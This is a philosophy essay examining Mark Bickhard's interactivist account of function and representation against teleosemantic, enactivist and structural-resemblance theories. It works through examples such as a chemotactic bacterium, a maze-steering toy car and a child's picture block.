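In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard says that a system can switch activities only if it can register a difference in its surroundings, it has at least two activities available, and the difference controls which one it performs. A complicated metabolism is not enough to make a system recursively self-maintaining. Bickhard imagines a cell that maintains itself because it "burns" sulphur through an elaborate series of reactions, but can do nothing else.

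### Serving a function and having one

For Bickhard, something *serves* a function for a self-maintaining system if it helps keep the system going. This contribution has effects now, so his objection that selected functions are causally idle doesn't apply to it. The duplicate lion's heart serves a function from its first beat. Functions are also relative to a system, since a parasite's heart serves a function for the parasite but may harm the host.

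Contribution alone can't explain malfunction, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing. Explaining malfunction requires a standard that the heart fails to meet, which Millikan finds in history and Bickhard finds in the rest of the body. Food and oxygen reach the tissues only if blood circulates, and blood circulates only if something in the heart's position pumps it. A *functional presupposition* of an activity is a condition that must hold for the activity to serve its function. The heart has the function of pumping because other activities in the body presuppose that something in its position pumps. They still presuppose this when the heart begins to fail, for as long as the patient lives. Bickhard can therefore distinguish failing to pump from merely not pumping without appealing to ancestors.

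Bickhard also has to distinguish functions from lucky effects. If a limp keeps a man out of an army that is about to be destroyed, it contributes to his survival, so by Bickhard's definition it serves a function. He mentions accidental contributions as an interesting challenge but leaves them to another work. His distinction between serving a function and having one partly answers the challenge. The limp does not *have* the function it happened to serve, because nothing else in the man's body depends on the limp.

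Bickhard reserves the term "proper function" for what the processes that build and run the body presuppose. Those processes don't depend on spectacles, so holding them up is not a proper function of the nose. It still seems to be a function of the nose when a short-sighted woman can cross the road safely only with her spectacles on, because her crossing presupposes that her nose holds them up.

In *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), Garson argues that organizational theories of function are too liberal and that three attempts to tighten them fail. Bickhard regards some of this breadth as an advantage, since it lets something serve a function before anything has that function. But a hurricane's winds draw in the warm, moist air that sustains it, so on his account they would serve a function for the hurricane. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the account. Bickhard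 can reply that serving a function, in his sense, only means helping a process continue, which the winds do.

### Does history come back in?

A further objection comes from Garson, who argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that each of the supposedly ahistorical theories he examines needs history to distinguish functions from accidents or to allow for malfunction. Christopher Boorse, for example, takes a trait's function to be its typical contribution to survival and reproduction in the species. If a disease damaged most hearts at once, pumping badly would become typical, and the damaged hearts would no longer count as diseased. Boorse avoids this by measuring what is typical over a long period that includes the past. On another theory, a function is a disposition to increase fitness in a creature's natural habitat. If the Arctic ice melted quickly, the polar bear's natural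 habitat would still be the icy one for a time, which suggests that "natural habitat" means the place where the species has recently thrived.

Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson misinterprets the theories he criticises. On Conley's reading, Boorse needs history to say what is normal for a species, but not to define function.

Bickhard's theory, which Garson's paper does not discuss, needs no averages or habitats to identify a failing heart. If every human heart weakened tomorrow, each body would still depend on pumping, so each heart would be failing. This seems a better answer to the problem of widespread disease than Boorse's.

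But this works only if other parts of the body still depend on the part that has failed. Someone blind from birth may have built a life around touch and hearing, so little of what keeps them alive depends on sight. Bickhard could point out that tear glands and eyelids are of little use unless the eyes see. But the fewer activities depend on sight, the weaker his grounds for saying the eyes have failed. On Millikan's theory, they have plainly failed, because seeing is what eyes did for this person's ancestors.

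### Why staying in existence should set a standard

Even if Bickhard's account classifies functions correctly, it isn't obvious why staying in existence should be a standard that anything can fail to meet. Rain helps to end a forest fire just as the fire's heat helps to keep it going, and nothing in physics makes one outcome better than the other.

Part of Bickhard's answer is a reply to an old argument that no such standard could come from facts alone. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the principle that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. The standard argument for this principle assumes that any new term in a conclusion abbreviates terms already in the premises, so we could rewrite any conclusion drawn from purely factual premises in purely factual terms. Bickhard objects that not all definitions are abbreviations. David Hilbert's axioms of geometry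 define "point" and "line" by stating how points and lines are related, without supplying a phrase that could replace either word. As Bickhard acknowledges, this objection defeats the standard argument but doesn't show how to derive norms from facts.

Bickhard's positive proposal appeals to thermodynamics. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) notes that a norm needs an asymmetry between good and bad, and that few distinctions in physics provide one. He finds it in the contrast between atoms, which persist without upkeep, and flames and organisms, which need upkeep to persist. Contributions to stability are functional relative to the system whose stability they support, though he does not claim that stability is good in itself.

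The asymmetry is real, but it shows only that a flame needs certain conditions to keep burning, not that a flame that goes out has failed. Bickhard's best defence is to keep the claim modest. If a norm can be any measure from which things may depart, as Millikan says, then continuing to exist is a norm, and so is doing what selection favoured in one's ancestors. Neither theory then has an advantage in explaining why there are norms at all. Bickhard's norm is attractive because it concerns the individual, since a bacterium that departs too far from it ceases to exist.

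Reproduction is a problem for Bickhard's account, which ties an activity's function to keeping the system in existence. Pacific salmon swim up a river, spawn and die. The journey does not keep the salmon in existence, so on this account it seems to serve no function for the fish, though it looks highly purposeful. Bickhard could treat the lineage as the system that maintains itself, but the norm would then belong to the lineage rather than the fish. González de Prado Salas makes the same objection to purposes derived from evolution.

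### From function to content

A heart's work depends mostly on other parts of the body, but a bacterium's swimming also depends on what is in the water. Bickhard finds the simplest form of representation here. In his view, a swimming bacterium anticipates that swimming will help it survive. Its activity therefore presupposes that its present surroundings are of a kind in which swimming helps. If they are not, the presupposition is false. Bickhard takes the presupposed conditions to be the content of the anticipation.

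On Bickhard's theory, the state that registers an increase in sugar has no content of its own, and neither does the frog's visual state. The bacterium's state only triggers swimming, which is the activity that has content. Bickhard calls this content implicit because nothing in the bacterium explicitly represents the conditions on which its swimming depends.

Bickhard reserves representation for systems that act on their surroundings and can switch between activities. A flame therefore does not represent oxygen as present, even though its burning presupposes oxygen. He has good reason to exclude the flame. It burns in whatever circumstances it exists, so it does not sort them, whereas a bacterium that swims in some circumstances and tumbles in others in effect sorts its circumstances into two kinds and can sort them wrongly.

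### The five requirements and a sweet substance

Bickhard sets five requirements for a theory of representation and argues that even this minimal case meets them:

1. **Detectable error.** If swimming does not go as anticipated, the anticipation is false, and the failure can affect what the bacterium does next.
2. **Accessible content.** The bacterium's preparation for how the interaction will go is a state of the bacterium itself, so its other processes can make use of it.
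3. **A comparable target.** The bacterium has to compare this preparation only with the actual course of its own processes, not with the water as an observer would describe it.
4. **Internally related content.** No system of this kind could swim in this way without presupposing the same conditions.
5. **Emergence.** A self-maintaining system can come into existence without any representation, but once it switches activities to stay alive, presuppositions that can be true or false exist too.

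The fifth claim is plausible, though Millikan's and Dretske's theories also start from things that don't represent. The other four are harder to satisfy together. Suppose that when the bacterium swims, it anticipates a rising signal from its sensors, and that a sweet substance in the water affects those sensors exactly as sugar does but has no food value. Swimming toward the substance can then produce the anticipated signal without helping the bacterium. A swim can also help the bacterium even if the signal doesn't rise.

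| The bacterium swims towards | Does the signal rise as anticipated? | Does swimming there help it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| more sugar | yes | yes |
| more of the sweet substance | yes | no |
| less sugar | no | no |
| a little sugar, leaving a lot of the sweet substance | no | yes |

A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of a sweet substance that isn't sugar wastes energy and may starve, even though its internal states match what it anticipated. When it leaves that substance for a little real sugar, the signal falls, so it tumbles and may turn away from the only food nearby.

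If the content is that the signal will rise, the bacterium can detect when that content is false, but it makes no error in swimming towards the sweet substance. The content then has nothing to do with food, and it is unclear why survival should supply its norm. If the content is that the surroundings make swimming useful for survival, swimming towards the sweet substance is an error. But the bacterium cannot detect this error while it swims, and when it leaves the substance for real sugar, it reacts as if it had made an error although it hasn't.

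Bickhard's account seems to need two different contents. The first is the set of conditions that an activity presupposes, which he defines as those under which the activity contributes to survival. This definition supplies the norm. The second is the anticipated course of the interaction, which he uses to explain how the bacterium can detect error, have access to content and make a comparison. The account meets all five requirements only by combining what is true of each.

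Bickhard could reply that he never required infallible detection. In the bacterium's usual surroundings, a rising signal and food go together, so a falling signal is a fair sign that swimming is no longer useful. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a correlation between an internal state and something outside. Millikan's frog relies on the same kind of correlation when its empty mouth indicates a mistake, so if Bickhard accepts the correlation for the bacterium, he should accept it for the frog too.

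### Does the presupposed content do any work?

Bickhard objects that content based on an animal's history makes no causal difference to the animal and is inaccessible to it. One can raise the same objections to the conditions that a bacterium's swimming presupposes, because they lie mostly outside the bacterium.

On the first complaint, his theory does better than its rivals that appeal to history. Two bacteria with the same organisation benefit from swimming under the same conditions, so the presupposed content is the same whatever their pasts, whereas the rats Lena and Rita differed in content on Dretske's theory. Whether the content is true also affects what happens to the bacterium, since one surrounded by sugar will live longer than one surrounded by the sweet substance.

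It doesn't follow that the content helps to cause the swimming. A key's shape determines which locks it would open, including locks that nobody has made. When someone turns the key, its shape helps to open the lock, but the fact that it would also open other locks has no effect. Similarly, the bacterium's organisation makes it swim and also determines the conditions in which swimming would be useful. Those conditions need not exist near the bacterium, so they can't be part of what moves it.

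Bickhard might appeal here to his general view that organisation has causal power. Jaegwon Kim argued that all causal power belongs to the most basic particles, so that a complex system's effects are only the combined effects of its particles. Bickhard replies that physics describes fields, not particles, and that fields are processes, whose effects always depend on how they are organised. If this is right, the bacterium's organisation is itself a cause. But it doesn't follow that the conditions this organisation presupposes are also causes. Bickhard has shown that content can depend on what is causally active now, which is an improvement on accounts that base content on history, but he hasn't shown that content is itself causally active.

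Bickhard argues that the system has access to its content because the content is internally related to the system's organisation. His own example of an arc counts against this inference, because an ant walking along the arc may have no way of finding the centre of the circle. Similarly, the bacterium's swimming may necessarily presuppose that the sweet substance is food even though the bacterium cannot find out whether it is. The bacterium has access only to its preparation for a rising signal and to the signal itself.

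Perhaps access requires only that a failed interaction can reveal that some presupposition was false. That requirement is sensible but weaker than the one Bickhard applies to Millikan's frog.

The bacterium's swimming is useful only if the water contains no poison and isn't about to boil, and no predator is waiting near the sugar. Bickhard's definition covers whatever conditions support the activity, so all of these seem to be part of the content. The definition has no restriction like the one in Millikan's theory that keeps oxygen out of the content of a beaver's tail slap. Bickhard considers it a strength that such content is implicit, and argues that trying to make it explicit largely creates the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that bears on an action. But if content includes everything on which success depends, it is hard to say what in particular the bacterium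 represents.

### Does Hundertmark's dilemma reach Bickhard?

Hundertmark argues that theories that base content on functions but leave out history face a dilemma. His main examples are Timothy Schroeder's and Bence Nanay's theories. Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation, so a brain state in a toad represents prey if a feedback system regulates it to correlate with the presence of prey. Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives). The state that guides someone's hand to a cup represents the cup's position and weight if carrying information about them would contribute to fitness.

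Both theories rely on dispositions. Schroeder's requires a system disposed to correct the state when it doesn't match the world, and Nanay's requires one disposed to turn accurate information into fitness. A thing's circumstances can hide a disposition without removing it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. Circumstances can also remove a disposition. A knight in good armour is not vulnerable, even though the same person would be vulnerable without it.

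The dilemma is whether an animal's actual body and surroundings are like the armour or like the cling film. If they are like the armour, content disappears too easily. In a pitch-dark room, nothing can correct a person's visual states to match the objects there, so on Schroeder's theory those states would have no content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no chance to improve its fitness, perhaps because it is badly injured or keepers control its breeding, would lose the contents that guide its actions. If the body and surroundings are instead like the cling film, the theory needs an account of which conditions are standard. Hundertmark thinks these are most plausibly the conditions in which everything works as designed. In biology, design refers to past selection, so the theory depends on history again.

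Hundertmark extends the dilemma to any theory of content that requires dispositions whose exercise depends on the wider surroundings. He cites Bickhard only as a critic of history-based content, but Bickhard's own theory seems to be one of these, because a bacterium's ability to keep itself alive by swimming depends on the water as well as on its own metabolism.

The part of the dilemma about surroundings does not seem to count against Bickhard. In a dish without sugar, swimming cannot help the bacterium, but it would help if there were sugar ahead, and this conditional fact is enough to give the swimming its content. Unfavourable surroundings make the content false without removing it, as a theory of misrepresentation requires.

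Damage to the body is a harder case for Bickhard. Suppose a bacterium loses the ability to digest sugar but still swims towards it. Bickhard allows presuppositions about the inside of a system, so he can say that swimming presupposes working digestion and that this presupposition is now false. But he then has to say which imagined repairs to the body are relevant. Swimming towards poison would be useful for some possible body, and we don't want to say that an ordinary bacterium's swimming presupposes such a body.

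Bickhard's account of having a function offers an alternative to the appeal to design that Hundertmark would expect from him here. Other processes in the bacterium still depend on digestion, just as a patient's other organs depend on a failing heart, and this dependence makes the loss count as damage without reference to the past. This works while most of the organisation remains. As more of it breaks down, less is left to determine what the damaged parts should be doing, and the content becomes less definite. That seems acceptable for a dying bacterium, so the dilemma does not force Bickhard to appeal to history in this case.

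One of Hundertmark's examples against Nanay is harder for Bickhard. People with total locked-in syndrome are conscious but can barely move, even their eyes. Suppose a patient with this condition feels a glass against her hand. If her perception consists in anticipating that she can grasp the glass, it is false, because she cannot grasp anything. Yet she seems to perceive correctly that something is touching her. Bickhard could say that she anticipates only what would happen if she could move. But then her paralysis has to count as a departure from a standard body. Because other people are keeping her alive, it is less clear that the rest of her present organisation can set that standard.

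### The enactivist doubt

Enactivists understand cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. They agree with Bickhard that cognition is closely connected to life, but some deny that its simplest forms involve content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss such an argument by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can produce states that track things in the world and guide an animal's responses to them. In their view, such a state need not represent that anything is the case. They think content requires social practices, which bacteria do not have.

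Hutto and Myin direct the argument at teleosemantics, but it is at least as strong against attributing representations to the bacterium. The link between its sensors and its swimming explains its movements, and adding that it represents the water as favourable doesn't help us predict any others. In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, Fulda similarly questions the assumption that goal-directed behaviour must involve representing the goal and the means to it.

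Bickhard replies that Hutto and Myin reject accounts of representation based on computation and information, then conclude that basic minds have no representations without considering his theory. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, also thinks they overlook existing solutions, including Bickhard's. On Miłkowski's reading of Bickhard, an indication that an action is possible has the implicit content that the action would succeed in certain circumstances, so it has conditions under which it is satisfied. Miłkowski adds that it is inconsistent to demand a complete theory of truth for simple minds while accepting that sentences have content, because we have no such theory for natural languages either.

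These replies show that Hutto and Myin have not ruled out content in simple systems, but not that the bacterium has any. Something can have conditions of success without being capable of truth or falsity. A key in the wrong lock, for example, is unsuccessful but not false. When Bickhard first calls an unsuccessful activity "false", he means that it is unfaithful to its nature as a contribution to the system's survival. A friend can be false in a similar sense, which is different from being mistaken about something.

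Mann and Pain separate two demands in Hutto and Myin's argument. One is that a state with content can be true or false. The other is that it presents its object in a particular way, just as someone may think of Venus as the morning star without realising that it is also the evening star. The bacterium's swimming does not seem to meet the second demand, because it presupposes the conditions that make it useful, however we describe them. Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory doesn't have to meet this demand, and Bickhard could say the same about his, but he still has to meet the first.

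Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, suggests combining enactivism with talk of representation by treating content as a useful tool in scientific models of a system, not an intrinsic property of the system. A biologist could then describe the bacterium as representing food without settling whether it really does. Bickhard cannot accept this, because the bacterium's content would depend on the biologist, and the regress of outside observers would begin again.

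Bickhard has a stronger case when an animal can choose among several actions. If a frog has two flies and a worm within reach, Bickhard argues, it needs an indication of each possibility to select one. Suppose the frog catches the worm, but one of the "flies" was really a dot on a screen. The indication that the frog could have caught and eaten something there was false, but the frog never acted on it, so a failed action can't explain the error. The bacterium's swimming offers no comparable reason to distinguish being wrong about its surroundings from simply being unsuccessful in them.

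## The toy car and its slotted card: content from shared structure

On Bickhard's theory, a bacterium's swimming gets its content from the conditions the swimming presupposes. A thing's structure is another present fact that could supply content. In 1996 Robert Cummins proposed that a structure represents things that have the same structure. Bickhard discusses one of Cummins's examples, a toy car with a slot for a card. The card has a groove that shifts from side to side along its length. As the card moves into the car, a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same structure as a maze, the car gets through the maze.

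Bickhard traces the idea to the ancient Greek view that like represents like, and to Aristotle's image of a signet ring leaving its form in wax. If the wax takes on the very form of the ring, the relation between the two forms is identity, which is internal in Bickhard's sense. But a form identical to its object can't misrepresent it.

The groove and the maze are alike in a looser way. O'Brien distinguishes first-order resemblance, in which two things share properties such as colour, from second-order resemblance, in which relations among the parts of one thing mirror relations among the parts of another. More exactly, at least some parts and relations of the first thing can be paired with parts and relations of the second, so that whenever a paired relation holds among parts of the first, its partner holds among the matching parts of the second. If the match is complete in both directions,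 the two things are isomorphic. Second-order resemblance doesn't require a representation to share the colour or shape of what it represents, so it avoids an objection Cummins himself had raised in 1989, that a brain doesn't become red and round when it represents something red and round.

This looks like what Bickhard wants. The groove is now in the car and steers it. Error is possible too, because Cummins separates a representation's content from its target, the thing the system applies it to. The card is in error if its structure doesn't match the maze the car is in. In a footnote, Bickhard notes that someone might credit theories of this kind with meeting two of his five requirements, accessible content and internally related content.

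### One wrong bend

A simplified version of the car shows how a mismatch leads to failure. The car starts facing north and advances one square at a time. Before each move, the peg keeps the wheels straight or gives the car a quarter turn to the left or right. The corridor runs one square north, then two squares east, then two squares north to the exit, with walls everywhere else.

| Steps on the card | Steps that match the maze | Result |
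|---|---|---|
| straight, right, straight, left, straight | 5 of 5 | reaches the exit |
| straight, right, straight, right, straight | 4 of 5 | crashes after three squares |
| straight, left, straight, left, straight | 4 of 5 | crashes after one square |
| straight, right, straight, right, left | 3 of 5 | crashes after three squares |

Reversing the fourth step sends the car into the wall to the south after three squares, and reversing only the second sends it into the wall to the west after one. Changing a bend in the groove but not the maze changes how far the car gets, so the groove's resemblance to the maze is causally relevant to the car's success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the same argument about maps.

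But closer resemblance does not always bring more success. The last card matches the maze in fewer places than the third, but it takes the car further because its mistakes come later. Success depends on where the card matches the maze and how the car uses that match. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, point out that the earlier paper did not explain success by similarity alone. According to that paper, representations that resemble their targets too much "become excessively complex themselves". A brain with limited resources cannot mirror everything, and a model that copies every detail of past cases may predict new ones badly.

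### The magnetic reader

Bickhard's first objection is that the card has no particular structure of its own. The material along the groove might be magnetised, with a strength or direction that varies. A car that read the magnetisation instead of the groove's sideways shifts would usually find a different pattern and take a different route. Bickhard concludes that the structure depends on how something reads the card, so the card is only externally related to its supposed content. He thinks this is easy to overlook because Cummins tends to discuss either mathematical structures, which we fix by stipulation, or objects like the card, whose structure seems obvious.

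The objection works against the claim that the card alone fixes the content, but it is weaker against the claim that the card and the peg fix it together. The peg is part of the car, and it determines which pattern steers the wheels. Bickhard concedes that treating the card as part of the system raises interesting issues, but he does not pursue them. He could hardly object in principle to treating the card this way, since in his own theory a sensor's state matters only because of what the rest of the organism does with it.

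In Mamak and Miłkowski's theory, content depends on a reader. They suggest that one stream of processing may sort activity in the visual cortex by shape while another sorts the same activity by motion, so that the activity carries a different content in each. Likewise, a card that steered one car by its groove and another by its magnetism would have two contents, one for each car.

### When the goal is to hit the wall

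Bickhard's second objection is harder to answer. If the goal is to hit the wall at a certain point, the card that guides the car to the exit is wrong, and one of the "faulty" cards may be exactly right. Whatever the car does, someone could name a goal it has met. The question of which structure the card is supposed to match is therefore normative, and Bickhard finds no answer to it in Cummins's theory. Without an answer, the car cannot detect its own errors, because even a bumper switch that registered a crash would not make the crash a failure.

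O'Brien does not discuss Bickhard, but his theory offers a partial reply. He accepts Nelson Goodman's point that resemblance is not enough for representation, since a man does not normally represent his twin brother. Following Charles Sanders Peirce, he holds that representation also involves an effect on a user. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington makes a viewer think of the Duke. A brain state changes how an animal is disposed to behave towards the thing represented. If we can describe these dispositions without mentioning further representations, there is no regress.

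These dispositions also narrow down what a state represents. The curvatures of a thermostat's metal strip resemble any set of things with the same pattern of relations, not just temperatures. O'Brien argues that the device's behaviour makes the strip represent the temperature of the surrounding air, and that the resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents. But the behaviour may not narrow the content enough. A thermostat hung above a radiator switches the furnace off while the rest of the room is cold, so its dispositions fit the strip's own temperature at least as well as the room's.

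The car's dispositions help explain why the card is about the maze the car is driving through and not about an identical maze elsewhere, but they don't explain why the car should get out. With one card the car will tend to reach the exit, and with another it will tend to crash, and neither disposition is more correct than the other. A rat that will starve unless it reaches food at the end of a maze is different, because on Bickhard's theory its survival supplies a standard of correctness. Millikan would base the standard on what such maps did for the rat's ancestors. A theory of structural content can adopt either answer, but the standard has to come from something other than the resemblance.

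### Does the resemblance turn the wheels?

O'Brien proposes that resemblance resolves the conflict he found among three common theses about content, the brain and behaviour. He argues that a representation that resembles its object reproduces something of that object inside the system. The curvature of a thermostat's strip, for example, is a continuous copy of the temperature, so the builder only has to connect the furnace to that copy.

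Whether this makes content a cause depends on what the content is. If the card's content is just the structure of the groove that the peg follows, then the content does turn the wheels. But countless other things have the same structure, so the content isn't about this maze in particular. If instead the content is that *this maze* turns right at the second step, it is about something definite, but being about the maze adds nothing to the steering, since the wheels would make the same turns on a bare floor. O'Brien admits that every theory of representation has to include relations between mind and world, and such relations are not intrinsic to the brain. The structure that steers the car is inside it, but that structure's resemblance to the maze also depends on the maze, which is outside.

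Mamak and Miłkowski report a similar objection from Kohár (2023). He argues that resemblance depends on the structure of the vehicle (the physical thing that does the representing, here the card), so this structure can explain the system's success without any mention of content. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that resemblance is a relation between two things and can't depend on only one of them. They are right about success, because the same card that guides the car to the exit in the original maze makes it crash after one square in a mirror image of the maze. Kohár's argument is stronger if we want to explain only why the wheels turn, because the groove, the peg and the axle explain that completely.

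Resemblance still affects what the car does, unlike the difference in history between the rats Lena and Rita, which gave their states different content without changing what they did or learned. Whether the groove matches the maze determines whether the car reaches the exit or hits a wall. If hitting a wall then affects what the system does next, the mismatch also has consequences inside the system.

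Shea faces the same charge. He counts structural correspondence as one of the relations that can determine content, and one of his cases is a rat's map of its surroundings in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Since he grants that we can sometimes identify the causes of behaviour in neural terms, a critic can say that the correspondence explains why the rat reaches the food but plays no part in moving its legs. Shea can accept this if he only wants content to explain why the behaviour suits the surroundings. O'Brien notes that some philosophers do settle for content that is relevant to explanation but causally inert. Bickhard would not, though his own account of the bacterium gives its presupposed conditions much the same role.

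### Correspondence and interaction together

The structural approach comes closest to Bickhard's when it requires the system to check its own representations. For Gładziejewski, a structural representation must share structure with its target, guide action towards the target through that structure, and be able to do so even when cut off from the target. The system must also be able to detect errors, and the toy car fails this last condition. Mamak and Miłkowski keep the error condition but do not require that the representation can work when cut off from its target, because a perceptual state can represent an object while remaining in contact with it. A car with a wall sensor could meet the error condition through the kind of coherence check that Bielecka and Miłkowski describe, stopping when the next step on the card is "straight" but the sensor registers a wall ahead.

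Mamak and Miłkowski apply this condition to a frog's bug detector and doubt that it represents anything, because amphibians don't seem to notice when they have swallowed a dummy. If the animal can't detect an error, they say, our attributions of content risk becoming "epiphenomenal theoretical glosses". This worry is close to Bickhard's complaint about Millikan's frog, but they reject the argument that the functions in teleosemantic theories cannot be causally relevant.

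Their formal account of partial resemblance compares two ways of sorting things into types. Each step on a card is left, right or straight, and so is each step of the route through the maze. In a perfect match, a step on the card is of a given type if and only if the corresponding step of the route is of the corresponding type. A partial match, or "infocorrespondence", requires this for only some steps and some types. By that definition, every card matches the maze to some extent, because even where the card goes left and the route goes right, neither goes straight. The existence of a match therefore does little to determine content, which must also depend on the degree of match and how the system uses it.

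That work again needs a standard of correctness. Mamak and Miłkowski say that a representational mechanism represents when it functions correctly, but they leave open which theory of function should define "correctly". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related difficulty for mechanistic accounts in general. These accounts explain how a state first comes to represent by describing its role in a system, but the paper argues that the system must already be organised to use the state as representing something. Bickhard's self-maintaining systems are one possible way to fill this gap, since they can exist before they represent anything and their survival provides a standard by which they can fail.

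Miłkowski has also published *Interactivism mechanized: bridging the gap between cognition, correspondence, and computation* (2025). Anyone who tries to reconcile interactivism with correspondence has to decide what correspondence contributes. Mamak and Miłkowski hold that it helps determine the conditions under which a representation is accurate. Bickhard accepts that an organism's anticipations are unlikely to be right unless contact with the environment guides them, but he denies that this contact has content. On his view, a groove that matched the maze would not represent it, though the match would help explain why the car's anticipations came true, if the car had any.

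## The child's block: from anticipated actions to objects and numbers

Unlike the toy car, a child playing with a wooden block has anticipations. She expects to see its back if she turns it round. But she also thinks of it as a thing that stays in the toy box overnight, and in a few years she will be able to think about the number three. Bickhard has to show that a theory built on anticipated actions can account for thoughts like these.

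### From a choice of actions to a web

Bickhard starts with animals that have to choose between actions. A frog with flies and a worm within reach, for example, needs an indication of each possible snap before it can select one. If these indications had to represent the actions and their results, the theory would explain representation in terms of representation. Bickhard suggests that they could instead work like pointers in a computer program, which lead to another part of the system without describing it. One pointer leads to the part of the frog that would carry out the snap, and another to the internal state in which a successful snap would end.

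Indications are also conditional. The frog sets one up for snapping to the left only if its eyes have picked out something there. Even when no flies are around, it remains true that the frog *would* set up the indication if a fly appeared. Conditional indications can be linked, because one action often makes another possible. In Bickhard's example, a person has to open the refrigerator door before getting a drink.

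In complex animals the links branch and join to form a web, which Bickhard calls the animal's situation knowledge. He calls the process of keeping it up to date "apperception". No animal could work out the whole web in advance, so in *Levels of Representationality* Bickhard distinguishes the part an animal has constructed from the part it could construct if it needed to. The second, implicit part helps explain why people seem to believe countless things they have never considered, such as that a green truck would hurt them if it ran over them.

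### Four views of a block

Bickhard's main example of a web is a toy block. In a simple version, the block has pictures of a duck, a cat, a ball and a star on its four sides, in that order. A child sees one side at a time and can turn the block in three ways.

| The child sees | Quarter turn left brings | Quarter turn right brings | Half turn brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | cat | star | ball |
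| cat | ball | duck | star |
| ball | star | cat | duck |
| star | duck | ball | cat |

The table contains twelve conditional indications, such as "if I see the duck and turn the block left, I will see the cat". As a graph, it has four points for the views and twelve arrows for the turns. The child can get from any view to any other, even if she only turns the block left, and no turn takes her outside the four views. Bickhard calls a group of indications like this "closed".

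The pattern also survives many changes. If the child drops the block, she has to pick it up before she can turn it. If she shuts it in the toy box, she has to open the lid. These changes add a step before the twelve indications but don't alter them. If someone burns the block, no series of actions will bring back any of the views. Bickhard proposes that representing a small object consists, at its simplest, in having a closed pattern of indications that survives changes like dropping the object or shutting it away, but not changes like burning it. Other kinds of thing have patterns that survive other changes. A tower of blocks also looks different from each side, but its pattern does not survive the tower being dropped.

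Bickhard credits this account to Jean Piaget, who described how infants come to know objects by acting on them. Bickhard says he can borrow it because both theories are based on action, though they differ in other ways. Following Piaget, he thinks infants spend much of their first two years building up such patterns. The patterns are useful because they extend an animal's world beyond what it can currently perceive. In Bickhard's example, an adult far from home assumes the living room is still there, even if getting to it would take a plane, a taxi and a train.

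The block also shows how a failed action can reveal a mistake. Suppose the toy box contains a second block, with a moon in place of the star, and the child mistakes it for the first. She sees the duck, turns the block left and sees the cat, then turns it left again and sees the ball, all as she anticipated. The third left turn brings the moon. She was wrong from the first glance, because it was already false that a right turn would bring the star, but she finds out only now. She can't tell from this failure whether she has the wrong block or someone has painted over the star.

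After two turns, everything the child has done has succeeded, but she is still wrong about a side she has not seen. In the same way, the frog that caught the worm was wrong about a dot it never snapped at.

### Contact and content

When the child glances at the duck, her visual system enters a certain state. Other scenes would have put it into other states, so this state distinguishes her present situation from those. Bickhard calls this *contact* with the environment. In his simplest case, an interaction can end only in state A or state B, so it sorts all environments into those that produce A and those that produce B. An animal in state A has no information about the A environments except that they produce A.

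*Content* arises when state A leads the animal to anticipate something. The indication that a left turn will bring the cat can be true or false, but the child's visual state can't. Bickhard thinks most other theories confuse the state with the indication. For instance, textbooks describe certain cells in the visual system as encoding lines, although the cells only respond differently when a line is present.

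Bickhard applies the distinction even to seeing that a line is straight. The image of the line cuts across the light receptors in the eye in a slightly irregular pattern. If the eye moves along a straight line, this pattern stays the same, whereas a curve would change it. To see the line as straight is to anticipate that the pattern would stay the same if the eye moved along the line, whether or not it does. Seeing red is similar, except that the pattern does change as the gaze shifts, because the receptors most sensitive to red are unevenly spread. Like the turns of the block, these changes form what mathematicians call a group. Any two shifts in succession have the same effect as some single shift, and reversing a shift undoes it.

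This explains well how a glance can be mistaken, since a line that looks straight may turn out to be curved. It is less convincing for a red flash that ends before the eye can move. Someone can be right that the flash was red, although looking again would reveal nothing. Bickhard could say that the content concerns what further looking *would* have revealed if the flash had lasted. But then the person can't check this content by interacting with the flash, and being able to make such checks was supposed to be the theory's great advantage.

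### The number three

A child can't handle a number as she can a block, so Bickhard looks for numbers in what the system itself does. If a child always tries a stuck lid three times before calling for help, the "three" is a property of her procedure, not of the lid. The system that carries out the procedure cannot represent this property, because it interacts only with the lid. Bickhard therefore adds a second system, which interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. This second system could tell a procedure that repeats three times from one that repeats twice. It also has properties that a third system could represent, and so on without limit.

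*Interactivism Imagined* (2026), which applies the theory to imagination, quotes a later statement of the point from Bickhard's book *The Whole Person*: the properties of first-level interactions "cannot be interactively represented by the first-level system itself".

On Bickhard's account, a child cannot skip a level, because the level above it would have nothing to interact with. He expects children to reach the second level at about age four, in most areas of knowledge at once, because this step probably depends on the brain maturing. Later steps need no new brain structure, so their timing should vary between children and between subjects. He reports that the developmental evidence seems to support both predictions. The account also implies that a three-year-old who hands over three blocks when asked must be relying on a first-level skill and does not yet represent three as a number.

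Telling threefold procedures from twofold ones is only contact by Bickhard's own distinction between contact and content. For the second level to have content, it must anticipate something, and Bickhard doesn't say what. It might anticipate that if the child knocks on the lid once for each pull, the knocking and the pulling will stop together. This could turn out to be false, and it concerns something that all threefold procedures have in common. Very large numbers need a further explanation, since nobody pulls a lid a trillion times. Perhaps a higher level could represent that counting can always go one step further. Bickhard offers his sketches of objects and numbers only to show that such thoughts are not an immediate dead end for his theory, which they do.

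### Is the thought about the block or about the child?

According to Bickhard, the child anticipates a range of possible futures for her own internal processes. He uses this to explain how she can compare what she anticipated with what happened. But it seems to imply that her thought is about herself. Bickhard replies that in anticipating these futures, she implicitly takes her surroundings to be of a kind that will make the interaction go as anticipated. The content is therefore about her surroundings, although the check takes place inside her.

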